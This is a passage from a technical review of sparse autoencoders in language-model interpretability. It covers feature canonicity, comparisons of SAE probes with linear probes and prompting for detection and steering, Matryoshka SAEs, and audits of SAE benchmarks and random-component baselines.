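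Whether two latents count as the same feature also depends on whether researchers compare their directions or their activations. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and identical activations. In their model of feature splitting, if a latent splits into two equal halves, each half has an activation similarity of about 0.71 to the original. For rare features, the correlation that Peng and colleagues used gives almost the same value, so a latent that had split in half could still count as persistent.

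Stability may not be a sign that a latent is atomic. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that TopK latents were more likely to reappear with a different random seed if many other latents had similar directions. Peng and colleagues interpret clusters of similar directions as molecules that share an atom. If both are right, some of the most stable latents are compounds. A latent in a crowded region may also be easier to match because more candidates are nearby.

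The latents without a match are hard to interpret as evidence for or against the theory. At a dictionary size of 4,096, about 30% of latents were not persistent, and at 32,768 more than half were not. Each of them might be a compound, the result of a badly chosen k, or a feature too rare for the larger dictionaries to learn reliably. Because nobody knows K, these possibilities are difficult to distinguish from a failure of the postulate. Peng and colleagues cite a proposal that might help, which is to choose the k at which learned directions are closest to right angles.

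The tests also used the final outputs of embedding models. A realist about language models mainly wants to know which variables a model computes with, and these are in its inner layers. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. Until someone does this, the evidence for persistent features in chat models is indirect. The tests partly answer the complaint in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that nobody had seen SAEs settle on a true set of features, since these SAEs settled on part of a set, but nobody can yet check whether it is the true one.

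### What other recovery theorems require

Other researchers have proved that SAEs can recover true features under different conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. Its result requires a limit on how many features each data point contains, and at least as many data points as features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full and unique recovery when features are so rare that almost every input contains only one. But with more features per input, an SAE's latents may represent some of them too weakly or lose them entirely.

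A headline about tennis contains many features at once. The recovery principle allows for that, but it also allows the latents' activations to be computed by any sparse function, while a standard SAE computes them with a single linear step followed by a cutoff. Nelson and colleagues doubt that such a simple encoder can find the sparse descriptions that the uniqueness theorems concern. If they are right, an SAE could have enough entries and the right k and still miss some atoms.

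Definitions of an atom also differ. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) gives its own uniqueness proof and claims that single-layer SAEs with threshold activations can reliably identify its atoms. But it defines atoms using a corrected measure of similarity between directions, so they may not be the same atoms that Peng and colleagues describe.

### Features with more than one dimension

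Some features may not be single directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to search for features that don't break down into separate one-dimensional parts. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations such as working out which day comes two days after Saturday.

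Peng and colleagues reply that separate atomic features can also produce a circle. They embedded all 366 dates, written like "January 1", and selected twelve latents related to months. When they plotted only the activations of these latents, ignoring their directions, the dates again formed a curve. They did the same for colours with eight latents. In each case, the shape came from which latents were active together, so a curved arrangement alone doesn't refute the theory of atomic features.

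However, we would see the same thing if the circle were the basic unit and each latent covered one stretch of it, as Bhalla and colleagues describe. The team also chose the latents by inspecting the data, so other choices might have led to a different result.

The postulate limits which circles are compatible with atomic features. Seven separate atoms for the days of the week would have to span more than two dimensions, because any three atoms in one plane could cancel out. A list of days that divides a flat circle into seven would therefore not be the model's atomic dictionary, even if every label were accurate.

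## How sparse autoencoders compare with probes and other baselines

Researchers who know which concept they care about can compare SAEs with several simpler tools. To detect the concept, they can label some examples and train a linear probe on the model's activations, or ask a model whether the concept is present. To steer a model towards the concept, they can write a prompt, fine-tune the model, or add a direction computed from a few labelled texts to its activations.

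A comparison is fair if researchers give both methods the same labelled examples and the same parts of each text, tune them with similar effort, and score them on the same concepts. Many published results, including some of the best for SAEs, fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each made up of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. The questions range from simple ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, to harder ones, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B with its published SAEs and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B.

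For the baselines, they recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text and trained five kinds of classifier on them, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and small neural networks. For the SAE probes, they passed the same activations through the SAE and kept the k latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, with k set to 16 or 128. They then trained a logistic regression on those latents alone. Both kinds of probe therefore used the same labels and activations from the same token, which makes this one of the fairest comparisons available.

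The team expected SAE probes to perform worse than the baselines when training data were plentiful, but hoped they would do better in difficult conditions. If one latent represents basketball, a few examples might be enough to find it, while a probe on thousands of raw activations could easily fit chance patterns in a small sample.

They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen "yes" example a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" example. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They compared two pools of methods, one with SAE probes and one without, to find out whether SAEs would help someone who already has the baselines. In each pool, they picked the method with the highest AUC on validation data held back from training, and then measured its AUC on separate test data.

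Suppose the best baseline has a validation AUC of 0.90 and an SAE probe has 0.91. The SAE probe is then selected from the larger pool because its validation AUC is higher. If the baseline scores 0.89 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.87, adding SAEs to the pool lowers the test AUC by 0.02.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC fell slightly. The difficult conditions did not change the picture:

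| Condition | What the team varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Pools with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Pools with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
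| Unfamiliar test data | Eight datasets with altered test texts, such as translations | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The team did not use pools for the last two conditions because the validation data there no longer resemble the test data and so are a poor guide to which method to pick.

The pool method may be a little unfair to SAEs, because each extra SAE probe is another chance to pick a method that did well on the validation data by luck. The researchers acknowledge this, but they also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and SAE probes had lower average scores there too.

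In one of the altered datasets, the team translated the test texts for detecting the phrase "living room" into French. A single latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. The latent was far more active on the English phrase than on translations into other languages, and was not active on the French one at all. The team also asked a language model to rank each probe's latents by relevance and removed the ones that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUC on altered data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, much less than the probes had lost.

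### How a weak baseline can make SAEs look better

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a dataset about biological weapons. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token.

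However, in this comparison the SAE probe reads the whole text and the baseline reads only one token. The Anthropic researchers had given their baseline the whole text too, by taking the highest value of each raw activation across all tokens, but this works poorly because a raw activation rarely means anything by itself. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. Once they added it to the baselines, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

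The same issue affects other favourable results. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, compares Kantamneni and colleagues' results with a positive study of SAE classifiers on Gemma models. The positive study used last-token baselines, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also differed in their data, classifiers and how they chose latents.

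A result on mislabelled data is more favourable to SAEs, which were less affected by the wrong labels but no more accurate overall. One of the 113 datasets consists of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on the original labels and tested them against the majority vote. On the sentences where the two sets of labels disagreed, a single latent did better than an SAE probe with 128 latents, which did much better than logistic regression. Over all the sentences, the three had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have done worse than logistic regression where the labels agreed.

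Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAEs do better, comparing eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, all with about 16,000 latents and trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probes on newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This result is relevant because the gap should close as dictionaries improve if the advantage reading is right, although a newer design does not necessarily have more canonical latents.

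### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Google DeepMind studied one concept, harmful intent, in more detail, in a test that contributed to its decision to give SAEs lower priority. Smith and colleagues counted a request as harmful whether or not the model agreed to help, and were mainly interested in how well probes worked on unfamiliar prompts.

The data consisted of 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples from a different distribution. The last group came from different datasets and included kinds of alteration that the probes had not seen in training. Some alterations added text meant to get a harmful request past the model's refusals, while others kept a request's alarming wording but made the task harmless. A probe that relied on alarming words, or on the style of one trick, would therefore make mistakes.

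A dense probe, a linear probe that can use every activation in the layer, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fit the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but did worse than the dense probe on the unfamiliar ones. The post calls that performance distinctly worse in its summary but describes the remaining gap as small in its detailed results.

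The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained on ordinary text rather than the model's conversations with users. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed about half the gap to the dense probe. In some cases, the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data had no clear advantage over fine-tuning.

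The team also tested whether the SAE had discarded information the probe needed, by training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, which draws on all the active latents at once. On familiar prompts, this probe's AUC was within about 0.002 of that of a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with fine-tuned ones. So limiting the probe to a few latents does not explain all of the SAEs' disadvantage.

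The SAE and dense probes used the same labelled prompts, but two aspects of the test put SAEs at a disadvantage. First, the team had used its SAEs to find misleading patterns in the prompts and removed them before the final comparison, which presumably helped the dense probe. Second, the dense probe was almost perfect, so an SAE probe could not do noticeably better. The test could show that SAE probes were worse at this task, but not that they would be worse at a task that is hard for dense probes. Smith and colleagues do mention one such comparison on a different safety problem, in which researchers at Apollo Research found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

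### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for both detection and steering. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers (two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B) from published lists of SAE latent labels. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that expressed it, and the Gemma model's ordinary responses served as negative examples. Methods that needed training data could use 144 examples per concept. The test set also included deliberately confusing passages that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

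The simplest way to get a direction from labelled examples is difference-in-means. A researcher averages the activations on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. How far a new activation vector points along this direction gives a detection score, and adding a multiple of the direction to the model's activations steers the model. The benchmark also included LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights, and ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains one direction for both detection and steering.

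| Method | What it uses for each concept | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | The concept's description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 72 positive examples | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 144 labelled examples | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 144 labelled examples | 0.914 | – |
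| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | The label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the examples | 144 labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The scores are averages over the four layers. For detection, SAEs had an AUC of 0.695, compared with 0.942 for difference-in-means. The comparison is uneven because difference-in-means had labelled examples, while the SAE latents were chosen only by their published labels. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose the best latent for each concept, the SAE's AUC rose to 0.917. Most of the original gap therefore came from choosing latents by their labels rather than from a lack of suitable latents. Wu and colleagues agree that inaccurate or shallow labels partly explain the poor SAE results.

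Even with the examples, a single latent still did slightly worse than the simple directions. But a classifier that just counted words had an AUC of 0.914, so many of the synthetic passages must have been easy to recognise from their vocabulary. The benchmark is therefore a weak test of whether SAEs can detect subtle concepts.

For steering, a language model judged each response on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it was fluent. Each rating was 0, 1 or 2, and the response's score was their harmonic mean:

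score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A response with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. Any response without a zero scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at least 83% of the SAE-steered responses got a zero on at least one rating. Stronger steering typically makes a model worse at following instructions, but steering that is too weak leaves the concept out. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept using half of the test instructions and scored the responses to the other half.

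Difference-in-means also did badly at steering, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs. Prompting did best by far, but it had an advantage over any method that changes activations directly, because the models had been trained to follow instructions. The SAEs for Gemma 2 2B were also mismatched to the model, because they had been trained on the version from before instruction training.

### Choosing better latents for steering

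In AxBench, choosing SAE latents with labelled examples made detection much better but steering slightly worse. A latent that responds to a concept in the input evidently does not always make the model write about it, so steering might improve if latents were chosen by their effect on the output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, developed a test for the second property. They worked out which words a latent's direction should make more likely. Then they gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplified the latent and measured whether those words became more likely. The test needs only one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. A latent for the word "primary" failed, and steering with it either did nothing or made the model repeat "school". A latent that promoted the word "hair" passed, and at a suitable strength the model wrote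 coherent sentences about hair. Few latents were good at both recognising a concept and producing it.

The researchers then kept only the latents that scored at least 0.1 on this test and steered Gemma 2 9B with them on AxBench concepts:

| Layer | SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | SAE, Arad and colleagues, filtered | LoRA | Prompting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
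| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 | 1.075 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But their SAE scores were already higher than the published ones before filtering, so some other difference between the experiments must account for part of the gain. Within their own runs, which give the closest comparison, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Filtering also removes the concepts whose latents fail the test, while the LoRA and prompting scores come from the original benchmark and cover all of its concepts. It is unclear how well LoRA would do on only the remaining concepts.

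*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) improved the labels instead. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users tag each post with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they looked for a tag that matched the posts on which the latent was often active. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

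However, LoRA's score came from different concepts, and common topics like baseball may be easier to write about than the concepts in AxBench. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, which supports this explanation. SAE steering and prompting can be compared more directly, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested both with the same labels and instructions. Prompting still had the higher overall score, but the gap in how well the responses included the concept had mostly closed. Good labels seem to make SAE steering much better at producing the intended topic, though it still damages the rest of the response more than prompting does. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form of damage that is more useful for research than in products.

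Another way to choose latents is to rank them by how strongly their activations are associated with the desired behaviour. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested this on several tasks and found that the top-ranked latents were not the best set for steering. Latents whose directions were similar to a linear probe's often worked about as well. Feature splitting would produce this result, because no single latent would then represent the whole concept. But a researcher who has trained a probe to find such latents could also steer with a direction from the same labelled data, so steering with the latents has to outperform that baseline.

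CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for steering the language in which a model answers, comes closer to such a comparison. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference-in-means scored 84.5 when computed from the original activations and 42.3 when computed from SAE latents. Both versions used the same formula, but their best settings were at different layers, so the researchers do not attribute the whole gap to the SAE.

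### Later results on detection

A later paper, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), compared several ways to monitor a model for a given behaviour. It found that SAE-based probes did better than probes on raw activations when compute at inference was limited. With enough compute, the best method was to describe the task to the model in a prompt and then train a probe on the resulting activations. The size of the SAE-based probes' advantage may depend on whether the raw-activation probe combined tokens equally well, because SAE-based probes of this kind can take each latent's highest activation across the text.

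Even an efficient SAE monitor uses more resources than a linear probe. *GateWatch* (2026) points out that SAE encoders can take up a lot of memory, especially when a monitor reads several layers. With a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, a probe that uses 16 latents needs only the 16 matching rows of the encoder, but with a TopK SAE it needs the whole encoder, because whether a latent stays active depends on how strongly all the others respond.

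The clearest commercial success comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company that built a detector of personal information for the Japanese technology company Rakuten. Goodfire trained probes on synthetic data and tested them on real data. It reports that SAE probes generalised better than the other approaches, and also did better on non-English text and when some labels were wrong. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average advantage for SAEs under these conditions, but SAEs could still have a real advantage on a particular dataset. However, the evidence is a company's account of its own product and covers a single task. Goodfire also says that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than language models used as judges, but this isn't a reason to prefer SAE probes to linear ones.

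An SAE probe's advantage can depend on the baseline. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used a language model's activations to predict whether clinical trials would be completed. An SAE probe was 7.9 percentage points more accurate than a probe on the model's neurons, but it could use the 24 largest activations for each token, while the neuron probe could use only two. The paper claims only that the SAE probe was "at least as accurate" as a probe on a dictionary of random directions, which could also use 24. The SAE had a clearer advantage in explaining the predictions. A language model's names for the SAE's latents passed accuracy tests far more often than its names for neurons or random directions.

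This kind of transparency is also the main attraction of a toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The paper identifies latents that were active more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, and uses a small set of them directly as a classifier, without further training. It describes the result as strong. The result shows that latents can be enough for a working detector whose decisions people can inspect, but not that the detector is more accurate than a probe trained on the same labels.

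No one seems to have repeated the full comparison on 113 datasets in 2026. *GateWatch* restates the conclusion that SAE probes do not consistently beat probes on raw activations, but cites the 2025 studies for it. The closest thing to new confirmation is *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which generated synthetic activations from known features and trained linear probes to detect the 4,096 most common ones. The probes averaged an F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. The probes were trained on labels for every feature and the SAE was not, so the labels explain part of the gap. The comparison is still the relevant one for someone who has labels for a known concept, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe in such cases.

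## Whether better features make a sparse autoencoder more useful

SAE dictionaries are not canonical, which may partly explain why SAE probes rarely do better than linear probes. But SAE probes have other disadvantages, some of which would remain even with a canonical dictionary. To find out how much the features matter, researchers have to improve them and see whether the SAE becomes more useful.

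### Why a probe can beat a perfect dictionary

A linear probe's score for an activation vector x is w · x, where w is the direction it has learned. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i and fᵢ is its activation, the score is the sum of four parts, and an SAE probe that uses k chosen latents has access to only some of them:

| Part of the probe's score | Formula | Available to the SAE probe? |
| --- | --- | --- |
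| Offset | w · b_dec | Yes, but it is the same for every input |
| Chosen latents | Sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over the k chosen latents | Yes |
| Other latents | Sum of fᵢ(w · dᵢ) over all other latents | No |
| Reconstruction error | w · (x − x̂) | No |

The SAE probe can still sometimes perform better, because the cutoff in each latent's encoder may remove interference that the linear score includes. But the probe usually has less information.

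Smith and colleagues isolated the effect of reconstruction error by training a probe on SAE reconstructions, which lowered its AUC on unfamiliar prompts by up to 0.048. Some of this error may come from missing features, which a canonical dictionary would include. But an SAE with all the right directions would still make errors if its encoder computed the wrong activations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a way to tell these causes apart with synthetic data. The method replaces the encoder with a slower search for a sparse description of each input, using either the SAE's learned directions or the true ones. If the search works well with the learned directions, the errors came from the encoder, but if it works only with the true ones, they came from the dictionary.

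Reducing reconstruction error does not always make an SAE more useful. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that squared error does not directly measure whether a given target can still be predicted from the reconstruction. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares an SAE with a fine-tuned version that reconstructs activations more accurately. Across eight tasks, probes that could use every latent averaged 93.69% accuracy with the original and 93.71% with the fine-tuned version.

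How much the other latents contribute depends on the concept. Training a linear probe on labels can give it any direction w, including a mixture of several features, whereas an SAE's directions are fixed before anyone chooses a concept. Even a canonical dictionary has a single latent for the concept only if it is one of the model's own features, and otherwise needs several.

Suppose a researcher wants to find texts about racket sports. The model has separate atomic features for tennis, badminton and squash, but none for racket sports in general. Each sport appears in 10% of texts, and no text mentions two of them. The label "racket sports" therefore applies to 30% of texts, and a classifier that always predicts "no" is 70% accurate.

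| Latents used | Texts marked positive | Positive texts missed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One perfect latent, for tennis | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| Perfect latents for tennis and badminton | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Perfect latents for all three sports | 30% | None | 100% |
| One compound latent, active for any of the three | 30% | None | 100% |

On a test that allows only one latent, the dictionary with the compound latent scores higher, although it is less atomic and doesn't distinguish between the sports. If the researcher wants only texts about tennis, the dictionary with a separate tennis latent scores higher, because that latent is 100% accurate, while the compound latent wrongly marks another 20% of texts as positive. A linear probe can handle both tasks, because it learns to add the three directions for the first label and to use one of them for the second.

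David Chanin, who led the study of absorption, measured this effect in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features and scored each by how closely its directions matched the true ones. He then tested how well the SAEs' latents detected single features or combinations of two or three, such as "A or B". The combinations imitate concepts like "the letter L", which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lowercase letter.

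If better features led to better detection, the SAEs would rank similarly on both scores. Chanin compared the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When the classifier could use only one latent, the correlation was 0.70 for single features and 0.48 for combinations. With 16 latents, the correlation for combinations rose to 0.87.

In this data, better features went with better detection if the classifier could use enough latents. But the benefit could be very small. With 16 latents, nearly all the SAEs detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the average similarity between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

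### Matryoshka SAEs

Real models have no list of true features to check against, but researchers can reduce a known fault, such as absorption, and see whether task scores improve. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a design named after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation vector several times, using a small group of latents at first and then larger and larger groups that include the earlier ones. Apart from a term that revives inactive latents, its loss is

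L(x) = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

In the team's main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, x̂₁ used the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and x̂₅ all 65,536.

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose that the latent for "starts with S" is in the smallest group and the latent for "short" is in a later one. The smallest group then has to reconstruct the word "short" without the "short" latent. If the two features are at right angles and each has a strength of 1, the squared error of x̂₁ on "short" is 1 when the "starts with S" latent is active and 2 when it isn't. Training therefore tends to keep that latent active on "short".

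At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. They needed an average of one latent for each first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. They also seemed to have fewer compound latents, because a meta-SAE (the second SAE that breaks latents into parts) explained 42% of the variance in their latents' directions, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. But they took about 50% longer to train and explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations (70%, compared with 72%).

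Bussmann and colleagues then tested whether the new latents were more useful:

- Sparse probing: the researchers chose the best latent for each of 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, and trained a classifier on it. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every sparsity level, and beat every other design when few latents were active.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR): the researchers trained a classifier on deliberately biased data, for example with gender and profession always linked, and then switched off the latents associated with gender. The score is higher if the classifier gets better at identifying professions. Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than the other designs.
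- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP): the researchers switched off the latents for one class, such as one profession. The score is higher if this harms the classifier for that class without harming the others. Matryoshka SAEs again did considerably better.

This is the most direct evidence from a real model that better features make an SAE more useful. Bussmann and colleagues think it suggests that other problems with SAEs may also be easier to fix than people thought. However, these tests mostly compare SAEs with one another, so they don't show whether SAEs are catching up with linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues had found no significant improvement across eight SAE designs.

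The new latents may also be useful without being more canonical. Because x̂₁ uses only 2,048 latents, training favours broad ones whether or not the model has broad features. In the racket-sports example, a Matryoshka SAE might learn an early latent for all three sports and do well in a one-latent test, even though the model has no such feature. The lower absorption rate is better evidence of a real improvement, because probes had already shown that Gemma represents first letters.

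The team also tested SAEs on models trained only to play board games, where researchers can define many likely features in advance, such as which piece is on a given square. Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the other designs at finding these features or at reconstructing the board, and did somewhat worse when many latents were active.

### Whether standard scores predict practical ones

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran eight tests on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They concluded that better reconstruction at a given sparsity, the usual measure of an SAE, does not reliably lead to better practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of the seven designs on this measure with fewer than 100 latents active, but they did best on five of the eight tests in the typical range of 40 to 200 active latents. The other three tests were reconstruction, how well a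 language model's descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, and removing hazardous knowledge of biology from a model.

Lower absorption did not reliably predict better scores either. Basic ReLU SAEs had the worst absorption scores of any design, but the largest ones had the best one-latent probing scores when more than 200 latents were active. The probing scores were all close, so this lead may mean little. Matryoshka SAEs' advantage on SCR also disappeared in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma 2 2B. Karvonen and colleagues think this may be because the smaller model represents professions and similar concepts less clearly.

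The best sparsity varied by task as well. Lower L0 often made latents easier for people to interpret, while TPP scores were best with more than 400 latents active. A canonical dictionary would have only one true level of sparsity, so it might not be best for every task.

Most of these results hold only if the tests are reliable. In 2026, Chanin checked six of them and advised researchers to stop using SCR and TPP, the two tests on which Matryoshka SAEs had their clearest advantage. When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. On the synthetic data, TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 latents were unrelated to how well an SAE had learned the true features. SCR scores had a correlation of 0.65 with it at that setting, but the correlation became negative at 50 latents or more.

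Chanin also tested a dictionary that contained 4,096 of the true features and always gave them the correct activations. On SCR, this perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin treats this as a fault in the test, which makes sense if the test is supposed to measure the quality of features. But someone who only wants to remove a bias from a classifier should prefer whichever SAE removes more of it. If SCR measures bias removal well, then better features were less useful here. The right interpretation depends on whether the score predicts success at removing a real bias, which synthetic data can't establish.

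The most reliable test in the audit was sparse probing on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, but even this test was poor at distinguishing SAEs with similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each, a different variant scored best with each random seed on many tests. On average, the tests' rankings of the four variants were almost unrelated to one another. If better features do make SAEs slightly more useful, most current tests would probably not detect it.

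### Dictionaries with random parts

Researchers can also make an SAE's features much worse, rather than better, and see how far its scores fall. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first used synthetic data to measure how many true features ordinary SAEs recover. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active on each input. To match this size and sparsity, they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20.

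| How often features occurred | SAE design | Variance explained | Features recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equally often | TopK | – | 99.9% |
| All equally often | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | About 67% | Almost none |
| Some much more often than others | TopK | 71% | 43% |
| Some much more often than others | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 71% | 7% to 9% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. TopK succeeded, so the features could be found. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained the same share of the variance, but TopK recovered about five times as many features. Reconstruction is therefore a poor measure of whether an SAE has found the right features. The data did not include the kind of general and specific features that lead to absorption,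 so it could not test the main advantage of Matryoshka SAEs.

The team then trained SAEs with partly random components on real activations from Gemma 2 2B. They built three kinds:

- Frozen decoder: every latent keeps the random direction it started with, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can change, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point.
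- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The soft-frozen version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, although most of its directions had hardly moved. By the end of training, it explained 86%.

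The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, each trained three times. The editing score comes from RAVEL, a test in which researchers try to change one fact in the model without changing related ones, for example by making it say that Paris is in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Probing accuracy, five latents | Editing score |
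| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also almost as easy to label as the fully trained SAE's. A language model's labels predicted the latents' activity with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.90, respectively. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents had labels with an accuracy above 0.7.

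Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is much worse at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder comes closest on editing but is much worse at five-latent probing. With five latents, the soft-frozen SAE's improvement over the guessing accuracy of 0.5 is only 64% as large as the fully trained SAE's. Across two designs and three sets of model activations, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

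The baselines are also not completely random. The frozen decoder's directions follow the overall pattern of variation in real activations. In the soft-frozen SAE, a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance of any latent matching a given feature exactly, but many latents could move partway towards one. When the team raised the required similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows much less movement, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and one-latent probing accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.637.

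Scores this high are still surprising, but the size of the dictionary probably explains some of them. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probing test uses the best one. The editing test learns which latents to change, so it can combine many directions that have no clear meaning on their own.

High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's features. This applies to the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs too, since one-latent probing was among the tests they did well on. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines and report how far the design beats them on each test. They present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

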